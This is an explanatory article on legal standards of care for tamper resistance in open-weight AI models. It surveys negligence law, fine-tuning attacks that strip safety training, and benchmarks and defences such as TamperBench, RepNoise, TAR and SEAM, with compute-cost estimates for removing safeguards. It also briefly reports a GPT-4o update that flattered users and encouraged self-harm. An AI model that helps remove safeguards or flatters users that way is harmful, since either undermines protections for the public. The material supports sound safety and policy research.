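# Legal standards of care for tamper resistance in open-weight AI models

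## Open-weight release and the legal idea of a standard of care

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers build safeguards into such models, mostly by training them to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a copy can remove these safeguards by training the model further, and outside testers have overcome most of the defences that researchers have devised against this, usually at low cost. A standard of care is the level of precaution that the law requires of people whose conduct could harm others. How high it should be for a developer who publishes weights is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that the British government published in February 2026, finds it unclear even who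 should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

### Weights, release and fine-tuning

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, uses a long series of calculations to predict how a text continues. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, and training sets their values. In each training step, software shows the model a batch of text, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After enough steps, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable computers needs nothing more from the developer. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop but almost nothing to copy.

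Bengio and colleagues describe the options for releasing a model as a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. All of these models are closed, because the weights never leave the developer. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, and at the far end of the scale it also releases the training data and code. Many people loosely call every downloadable model "open source", although most developers don't release their data and code. Whether they do matters little for safeguards, because anyone with the weights can run and change the model.

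The usual way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new data. It works like the original training but uses far less data and costs far less. Many people want open weights because fine-tuning lets them adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking without paying to build one. But fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. An attacker can get these examples by prompting the model to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Tampering covers all such changes, and tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards while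 keeping the model useful.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to help with a biological weapon either because it has the relevant knowledge but refuses to provide it, or because it never acquired that knowledge.

Models learn to refuse late in development, when the developer fine-tunes them on sample requests and the responses they should give. This changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Researchers call the result a "wrapper", a thin layer of behaviour over capabilities that a little further training revives. Jain and colleagues used the word in 2023, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still uses it.

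Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite findings that unlearning tends to obscure this knowledge more than it removes it, even though the model may appear to lack it in a test. They also cite findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) start from the same observation and look for a remedy in the original training.

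Data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data, gives longer-lasting protection than defences added after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents on biology with possible weapons uses. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier post-training defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

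The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, and an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents beat every defence in the study. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model would have to retrain it to filter that knowledge out. The most important decision for tamper resistance may therefore come long before anyone thinks about release.

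### What the developer gives up on release

A company that runs a closed model can supplement training with separate programs that screen what users type and what the model returns. The developer of an open-weight model can publish similar filters with the weights, and these prevent accidents and deter unskilled abusers. But the filters run on the user's computer, and the user can leave them out, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer therefore has only the safeguards in the weights themselves to stop a determined abuser.

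The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor how people use it after release. They run the weights on machines the developer cannot access, so it does not learn when someone removes the safeguards or what they do afterwards. The operator of a closed model, by contrast, can check who its customers are, notice a suspicious run of questions and close the account. An open-weight developer can inspect altered versions that people post publicly, or infer patterns of abuse from similar closed services, but Tse and colleagues concede that these methods still leave it with less information than a closed model's operator has. The lack of records also makes it hard to trace a harmful act to a particular model, which makes a later legal case harder to prove.

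Release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would stop many casual users, but every existing copy would still work. OpenAI could publish a repaired version but could not make anyone adopt it. An attack discovered a year after release would therefore work on every unrepaired copy.

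One skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for people with no skill to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The typical user's ability is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a safeguard gives. Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, but the company that runs a closed model can respond when that happens.

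### How far open models trail closed ones

All of this would matter less if open-weight models were weak. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives somewhat longer lags than Kimi's, with an average of four months for January to May 2026 and six to seven months for hacking skills as of October. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

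A lag of a few months is short, given the warnings that closed developers have already issued. O'Brien and colleagues recount that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best open-weight models now match much later Claude models in general ability. General ability scores do not measure knowledge of weapons, but the developer of a leading open-weight model can hardly treat the possibility of such help as remote.

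### Negligence and its four elements

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In English, American and related legal systems, a claimant must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, in principle requires everybody to take reasonable care to avoid harming persons or property. How far the duty extends is less certain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that developers owe a duty to their customers, and possibly to other people who use or interact with their products. The victim of an attack that a modified model made possible may never have used or interacted with the model, so their connection to the developer is even more remote.

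Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. A bad outcome alone does not prove breach, since a developer may act reasonably in releasing a model that later contributes to a disaster. Courts compare the developer with a reasonable person in the same position, and *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the usual rule that experts must show care that matches their superior skill and knowledge. Tamper resistance is legally relevant mainly to the question of breach. A court would ask what the developer did to protect the safeguards, what it knew about their weaknesses, and what else it could have done.

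The claimant must then show that the breach caused the harm. With open weights, the harm often comes through a downstream modifier, someone who alters the released model and uses it or passes it on. The developer can argue that this person's act broke the chain of causation. It can also argue that the attacker would have done the same harm with another model.

The last element of negligence is damage, such as injury or the destruction of property. Exposure to a risk, however grave, does not ordinarily count, so a model with weak safeguards could circulate for years without giving anyone a negligence claim.

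The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Union abandoned in early 2025, used "duty of care" for what lawyers elsewhere would call the standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reproduces the directive's definition of the term as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law", intended to avoid damage to interests such as life, physical integrity and property.

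### Courts after harm, regulators before release

A court in a negligence case judges one developer's conduct after someone has suffered harm. It asks what a reasonable developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. A regulator sets requirements in advance for every developer in its jurisdiction, and can penalise a breach even if nobody gets hurt. It can require a particular test before release, or forbid the release.

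This difference is unusually important because open release is permanent. A court can order compensation, and the prospect of paying it may make other developers more careful, but a court cannot recall the weights. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that if policymakers rely on liability, judges and juries with no particular expertise are likely to write the first substantive standards for AI. A regulator can hire experts, but it has to set its requirement before anyone knows which defences will last, and a national regulator has little power over foreign releases. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

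In practice the two routes are connected. Courts in the United States often look to customs and standards when they decide what care was due, and official guidance may influence their view of what was reasonable. A court could use a test that a regulator recommends today to judge a defendant's conduct years later.

### An example release

Suppose a developer has trained a capable model on unfiltered text, and its own tests show that the model has dangerous biological knowledge. The developer trains the model to refuse questions about the subject and adds a defence meant to preserve those refusals through fine-tuning. The defence withstands thousands of training steps in the developer's tests, but outside testers undo it after several hundred. The developer still wants to publish the weights. Has it done enough to meet a legal standard of care?

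The figures are realistic. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while independent tests have found resistance to several hundred steps at best. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard an attacker would find it to obtain suitable training data.

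The developer could instead filter the data and retrain the model, at great expense. It could withhold the weights and offer the model through an API, where it can screen requests and close accounts. It could also release the model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging gives the developer time to find problems, but it does not strengthen the defence once the weights are out.

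The developer can argue that it used about the best defence that could be added to a finished model, and that it paid for a test many of its competitors skip. A claimant would reply that the developer knew from the test that the defence would fail, and published the weights anyway when it could have kept them on its own servers. Both accounts are accurate, so the dispute depends on whether the law should compare the developer's conduct with the best defence available for an open release or with the option of not releasing the weights.

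## What tamper resistance is and how it is measured

In the example release, the defence lasted much longer in the developer's own tests than in outside ones. Both results can be correct, because a defence that survives one attack may fail against another that uses more data or better-chosen settings. Calling a model tamper-resistant therefore means little without stating the attack budget, which is the training steps, data, money, time and skill that the testers allow the attacker.

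Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can only make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree. A complete claim about it has the form "no attack within budget B makes the model more harmful than level H while preserving at least a share U of its usefulness". If a legal rule omitted one of these values, developers could choose it to suit themselves, and almost any model would pass if the budget were small enough.

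### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out conditions that a defence should meet and calls a model "immunized" if it meets them. It assumes that the attacker cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who could would not need to tamper with an existing one.

**Resistance.** The developer chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and a maximum acceptable level, φ. Let M\*(t) be the defended model after t steps of harmful training. Strong resistance requires

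f(M\*(t)) ≤ φ for every t,

however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, which the developer tries to push beyond what the attacker can afford.

In law, a requirement of strong resistance would impose a duty of result, meaning a duty to achieve a stated outcome, against attacks of any size. If Casper and colleagues are right, every developer of an open-weight model would breach it. Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights, but a model locked this way would no longer be open in the usual sense. A requirement of weak resistance would impose a duty of result only against attacks within a stated budget, and a regulator could check compliance by running the attack.

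The regulator would also have to set φ, which Rosati and colleagues leave to the defender. They discuss two levels. Under the stricter one, the model must be no more harmful after the attack than the original safety-trained model was before it. Under the looser one, the defended model need only be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They accept the looser level as an early research goal, but do not think a method that meets only that level should be called a defence.

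**Stability** requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. A legal version would need to replace "about" with a number, and it would stop a developer from passing the resistance test with a model too damaged to use. Rosati and colleagues add that the defence should not make the model easier to jailbreak.

**Generalization.** The defence must hold against harmful data that the developer did not use in building it. A legal requirement to this effect would have testers choose the attack data and keep it from the developer until the test. Rosati and colleagues distinguish new data from the same domain, such as fresh examples of toxic text, from data in a different domain. They consider how much resistance across domains is realistic to be an open question, so a rule would be safer if it listed the dangers it covers.

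**Trainability** requires that users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data in roughly the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, because a model that nobody can retrain for any purpose still resists attack. A legal standard that included it would protect people who adapt models for legitimate work. Rosati and colleagues also argue that it helps safety, because people with no bad intentions will want to remove a defence that blocks harmless training.

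The framework covers only fine-tuning on example responses. It omits reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores, and direct edits to the weights, so a statute that copied it would not require testing against either. Rosati and colleagues also want developers to disclose the conditions under which a defence breaks and to try adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees the defence first and tailors the attack to defeat it. Legislators could turn these recommendations into a disclosure duty without setting a pass mark.

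Some researchers have looked for a mathematical property that would guarantee resistance. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses the condition number, which describes how much the curvature of a model's error varies with the direction in which its weights change. A high condition number tends to slow training, though the analysis covers only simple linear models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that harmful training can still progress quickly despite a high condition number if the error falls steeply near the released weights. A developer could therefore publish a model that has a high condition number but is quick to retrain, which is a good reason to base rules on test results.

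### Harmfulness and usefulness

An attacker needs a model that is both willing to help and competent enough to do so. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show that tampering can leave a model willing but much less competent. When they tampered with Qwen3-8B and looked only for the most harmful-seeming result, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would yield about 10%, since each question has ten options. A model in that state may comply with every request, but it is unlikely to give much practical help with a difficult crime, so counting the attack as a success would overstate the danger.

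The opposite error is to credit a defence that made the model much less capable before anyone attacked it. Hossain and colleagues tested a published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks. Before any tampering, the defended model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%. A test therefore has to compare the released model with both its undefended counterpart and its tampered version.

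The result also depends on how much usefulness the model is allowed to lose. Hossain and colleagues discarded any attack that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%, so a model that began at 59% could fall to about 53%. When they allowed a 20% loss, they found more harmful models. A developer who chooses the limit could make a safeguard look stronger by setting a low limit, which disqualifies more attacks.

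MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for some abilities. When a model's score on it fell by a tenth or more, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79–89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills showed no such relationship, so a rule about biological weapons would need a separate test of whether the tampered model can still do biology.

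### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a set of tests for comparing models under the same conditions. They applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters (individual weights), including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering. Two trained the model on harmless data, to represent accidental damage, six trained it on harmful data, and one changed its internal activity while it ran.

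For each pair of model and tampering method, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The attack on internal activity instead ran with fixed settings because a search would have taken too much computation. A second language model then scored the responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful of the trials within the 10% limit.

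Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended original's, but the TAR model had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving usefulness.

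One of their side experiments shows how much measured tamper resistance depends on the attack budget. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the training data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defence they tried scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully report the first result, and a regulator who did not ask about the attack budget would have no reason to doubt the model's tamper resistance.

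Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though far less. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. One defence that did almost nothing against malicious tampering lowered that average to 0.26. The law could reasonably treat accidental damage separately, since a modest defence may help prevent it.

The results are stronger evidence of failure than they could be of success. One damaging attack is enough to show that tamper resistance can fail, but a low score after 40 trials would not rule out a damaging attack that the search had not tried.

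The scores also do not measure real-world harm. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, whether a person could follow them, or whether the same help was available elsewhere, so a score of 0.74 does not mean a 74% chance of harm. Scores vary with the judge as well. Under malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with the main judge and 0.62 with a smaller one that Hossain and colleagues used as a check. If the pass mark were 0.7, whether the model passed would depend on which judge was used.

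Model size also complicates the comparison. The smallest models scored lower after tampering, mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. They refused about as often as larger models. Hossain and colleagues ran smaller searches on two bigger models. After harmful fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93. Size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model, but they tested nothing larger. They also studied only trained refusals, so their results do not apply to data filtering.

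### Measuring throughout the attack

Suppose one model keeps its safeguards for 400 steps and another loses them by step 50, and both are equally harmful at step 500. A test that looks only at the start and the end would rate them the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score called the tamper resistance integral, which takes in the whole attack. At each check they multiply safety by capability, then add up the results over the run:

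tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Here T is the length of the attack in steps. Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The two are multiplied at each step and the products are then added up, so a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so they are in effect averages over the run.

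Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence against tampering, scored highest at 0.358. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama of a slightly later version scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions per test. A TAR model came last at 0.145, with average safety of 0.917 and average capability of 0.144. Guessing among the four options on the biology test would give a safety value of about 0.75, so a value of 0.917 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

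A drawback of using the integral as a pass mark is that it combines safety and capability, which courts may want to consider separately. A model with safety of 0.5 and capability of 0.6 scores 0.30, and so does one with safety of 0.75 and capability of 0.4, though the first retains far more knowledge of hazardous biology. The underlying curve would be more useful to a court because it shows roughly when the safeguard failed.

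### Units for an attack budget

Casper and colleagues name the lack of a common unit as one reason why results are hard to compare. A rule could express the budget in any of these:

| Unit | What it counts | Difficulty for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the weights | A step can cover few examples or many |
| Examples | Training texts processed | Texts differ in length, and attackers can reuse them |
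| Tokens | Words and word fragments processed | Each costs more to process in a larger model |
| Computing operations | Arithmetic performed | Leaves out labour and data |
| Dollars | Rental of chips, and perhaps wages | Prices change |
| Skill | Expertise of the attacker | No agreed scale, and others can download one expert's result |
| Access to data | Whether the attacker can get suitable texts | Varies by subject and over time |

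Steps are the most common unit and the easiest to misread. The number of examples in a step is called the batch size, so

steps × batch size = examples processed.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's 500 steps used a batch size of 8, for a total of 4,000 examples. The longest TamperBench attacks ran for 1,024 steps with a batch size of 16 on each chip. On a single chip, that is 16,384 examples, or about twelve passes through a set of 1,350.

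Casper and colleagues contrast defenders' claims, which they count in examples, with outside tests, which they count in steps. With a batch size of 16, 300 steps are 4,800 examples, so some of the apparent gap may come from the change of unit. Hossain and colleagues cite the same passage but give both figures in steps. An expert witness who repeats either version in court should expect to be asked about batch size.

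Computing operations are a steadier measure of an attacker's effort than clock time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which covers prompting attacks, recommends them because the choice of chip and software can change the running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack harder. Dollars are easier for a court to grasp, but the cost of the same computation changes over time. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 on one-year contracts. A $20 budget would have bought almost 12 hours at the first price and 8.5 at the second.

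### What thousands of steps cost

Casper and colleagues remark that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This claim can be tested on an attack of 5,000 steps against a model with eight billion parameters, with a batch size of 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in TamperBench.

- 5,000 steps × 16 examples = 80,000 examples
- 80,000 examples × 2,048 tokens = about 164 million tokens
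- 164 million tokens × 8 billion parameters × 6 = about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

By a standard approximation, training needs 6 operations per parameter for each token. If an H100 performs 300 trillion useful operations a second, a cautious assumption of about 30% of its advertised maximum, the job takes 7.3 hours on one chip.

On 16 October 2026 an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The list price of $2.73 that Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives for one marketplace is almost identical. The last step is then

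7.3 GPU-hours × $2.74 = about $20,

or about $26 at the median advertised rate of $3.53 that EconoTimes also reports. Eight chips working together would finish in about 55 minutes for roughly the same money. For a model of this size, then, the remark is right about the cost, and right about the time if the attacker rents several chips at once.

The cost of tampering rises with the size of the model. The same attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $175, and the largest models need many chips just to hold the weights. Tampering still costs far less than the original training. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models had about seven billion parameters, did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000.

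The $20 covers one successful run by someone who already knows which settings to use. Searching for those settings with 40 runs of that length would cost about $800 and take extra work to prepare and check. The next attacker could then copy the settings for free. A rule that sets an attack budget should therefore state whether the budget includes failed attempts.

The $20 figure also excludes the training data, which matters most when the attacker wants to teach the model something it never learned. A defence that forces the attacker to collect 80,000 texts on the dangerous subject may give real protection if those texts are hard to find, even though the computing costs $20, but it gives very little if they are easy to download.

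## How current defences work and how long they last

Retraining a model to do harm is useful to an attacker only if the result is both harmful and capable, so a developer can defend the model by preventing either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen published defences into these two strategies. Twelve use what the survey calls anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour during the attack. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn the behaviour but is meant to make the same training ruin its general ability. With either strategy, the developer has to finish its work before release, whereas the attacker sees the released weights first and then decides how long to train.

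Most of these defences change the objective of the developer's own training. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. Zloczower and colleagues distinguish harmful loss (L_h), which is high when the model is bad at answering harmful requests, from capability loss (L_c), which is high when it is bad at ordinary tasks. An attacker wants to lower L_h without raising L_c. For each batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The defender looks for starting weights from which this procedure works badly for an attacker but normally for everyone else.

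### Representation noising

As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into lists of numbers, called activations or representations, which later layers use to predict the next word. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful material intact. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model until its activations on harmful text look like random noise, so that an attacker's training has little to build on. The developer minimises

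L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary abilities. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the three terms.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, an early open-weight chatbot from Meta, with attacks that used up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. The strongest attacks raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score never exceeded 0.13. This protection depended on the noise term, since a version trained without it ended between 0.70 and 0.77. Extra training in refusals gave no protection.

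These are good results against the attacks in question. They rest on the theory that a model which has lost the information must relearn it from scratch. Later work, including *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes that removing the information is enough.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took a more direct route. Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack during the developer's own training:

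1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The software runs several different simulated fine-tuning attacks on that model.
3. It measures the outcome of each attack and adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would end worse for the attacker.
4. In the same update, it corrects any damage to the model's performance on harmless text.

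The developer repeats the last three steps many times. In symbols, with θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the aim is to minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when an attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two λs balance resistance against usefulness.

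How long a defence lasts depends heavily on how the developer defines a failed attack. An earlier method made the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then fell again, so an attacker who continued for slightly longer would have succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word after an attack, and eventually it stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

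TAR's inventors reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They tested it against as many as 28 attacks, many of which were not used in its training. The tests were more demanding than most because the researchers added new attacks whenever they found one that beat an intermediate version. They also saw a legal use for the method, warning that a developer whose model malicious people can easily customise might unintentionally breach its duty of reasonable care. But they assumed an attacker limited to 1,000 to 5,000 steps, so even by their own account TAR offered only what the immunization framework calls weak resistance.

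### Self-destruction

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that a determined attacker will lower the harmful loss and try to make the attacker pay for it in capability. Their method, SEAM, compares two gradients: g_a, calculated on harmful answers, and g_b, calculated on ordinary tasks. The developer minimises

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pushing it towards −1 makes a step that improves the model at harmful answers worsen it at everything else. L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse, and without it the model was close to useless even before an attack.

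Before any attack, the defended Llama-2 model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. Users could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. Under the most aggressive of the main attacks, which ran for 250 steps on 1,000 examples, its average fell below 30%, and on some tests it did little better than guessing. Gentler attacks left its abilities intact but produced little harmful behaviour.

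Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main series succeeded. One attack elsewhere in the paper did meet this definition. It used data covering kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on, and at the gentlest setting it produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack. Wang and colleagues leave to later work whether SEAM would survive an attack that targets one harmful task while trying to preserve the model's abilities, and whether it works on very large models.

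The name "self-destruction" also overstates what the method can do. An attacker who ruins a copy of the model loses only that training run, because they still have the original download and can start again.

### Four templates

Zloczower and colleagues find that the training objectives of the fifteen defences take four forms. In each form, L_align stands for the usual goals of refusing harmful requests and doing ordinary tasks well.

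| Template | What the developer minimises | Examples | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-alignment basin | The worst value of L_align(θ + δ) over small changes δ, plus λ · L_c(θ) | Vaccine, VAA | Changes up to a set size |
| Harmful-information removal | L_align − β · L_h + α · R_purge | RepNoise | Representations that exist before release |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks similar to the simulated one |
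| Coupling trap | L_align + L_couple | SEAM, SDD | The trained link between harmful and ordinary learning |

R_purge penalises useful structure in the activations on harmful text, R penalises whatever outcome the developer wants to prevent after the simulated attack, and L_couple ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere. The robust-alignment basin template trains the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations shift in the worst possible direction, up to a small set limit.

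The last column contains the survey's main argument. Each objective assumes a limited attacker, but a real attacker can exceed those limits once the model is released. Enough training moves the weights beyond the region the developer prepared. This implies that resistance will wear off as an attack continues, but not how soon, which is what matters for a legal standard.

### What "broken" can mean

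Researchers call a defence broken in three different situations. In the first, the defence delays the attacker, who gets the same result after more steps. This may be a small obstacle, since the extra steps can run unattended overnight. In the second, the attacker has to give up something scarce, such as expert time, hard-to-find data, a large sum of money or much of the model's usefulness. In the third, the attacker removes the defence with very little effort, because a training run that works on an undefended model works about as well on the defended one.

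When a developer reports that a defence held for 3,000 training steps and a critic reports that outsiders broke it, both may be describing a defence that delays attackers without stopping them. A court would need to know how much time and money the extra steps took the attacker.

### Early tests of RepNoise and TAR

The TAR paper posed the first serious challenge to RepNoise, finding that it lacked robustness to the paper's attacks. Wang and colleagues later compared their own defence, SEAM, with rivals including RepNoise and TAR, and most of the rivals failed as the attacks grew stronger. Developers of a defence have a reason to look hard for weaknesses in competing methods, so their findings about rivals deserve more weight than their findings about their own work, but less than tests by people with no defence to promote.

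Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, the original conclusions did not hold when the random seed, training software, learning schedule, prompt wording or fine-tuning data changed. The random seed is a number that fixes chance details of a run, such as the order of the examples. Changing it takes no skill and only one more run, so a defence is trivial to remove if a new seed is enough to defeat it.

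The re-evaluation also gives developers a reason to test a defence with several seeds, since one that holds in a single run may fail in the next. Repeating the test requires only ordinary software and very little money. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to apply, and because earlier testers had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

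### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training a defended model. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. This made 72 runs, plus twelve on undefended models for comparison. Each run went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, for a total of 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. They did not tailor the attack to any defence.

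All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, or within 1,125 steps. The undefended model's rose over much the same period, so the defences caused little delay. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. If processing 80,000 examples on a model of this size costs about $20, an attacker could remove any of the six defences from this model with three passes through 9,000 examples, for no more than about $7.

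The figure of 72 out of 72 counts any rise, and the smallest was only 0.022, so the results were less uniform than it suggests. VAA, which puts extra emphasis on the safety examples that the model handles worst, kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B-β at or below 0.069 in every run. But the defended Zephyr started with a general score of 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended version, so a developer who released it would have given up more than a third of the model's measured ability.

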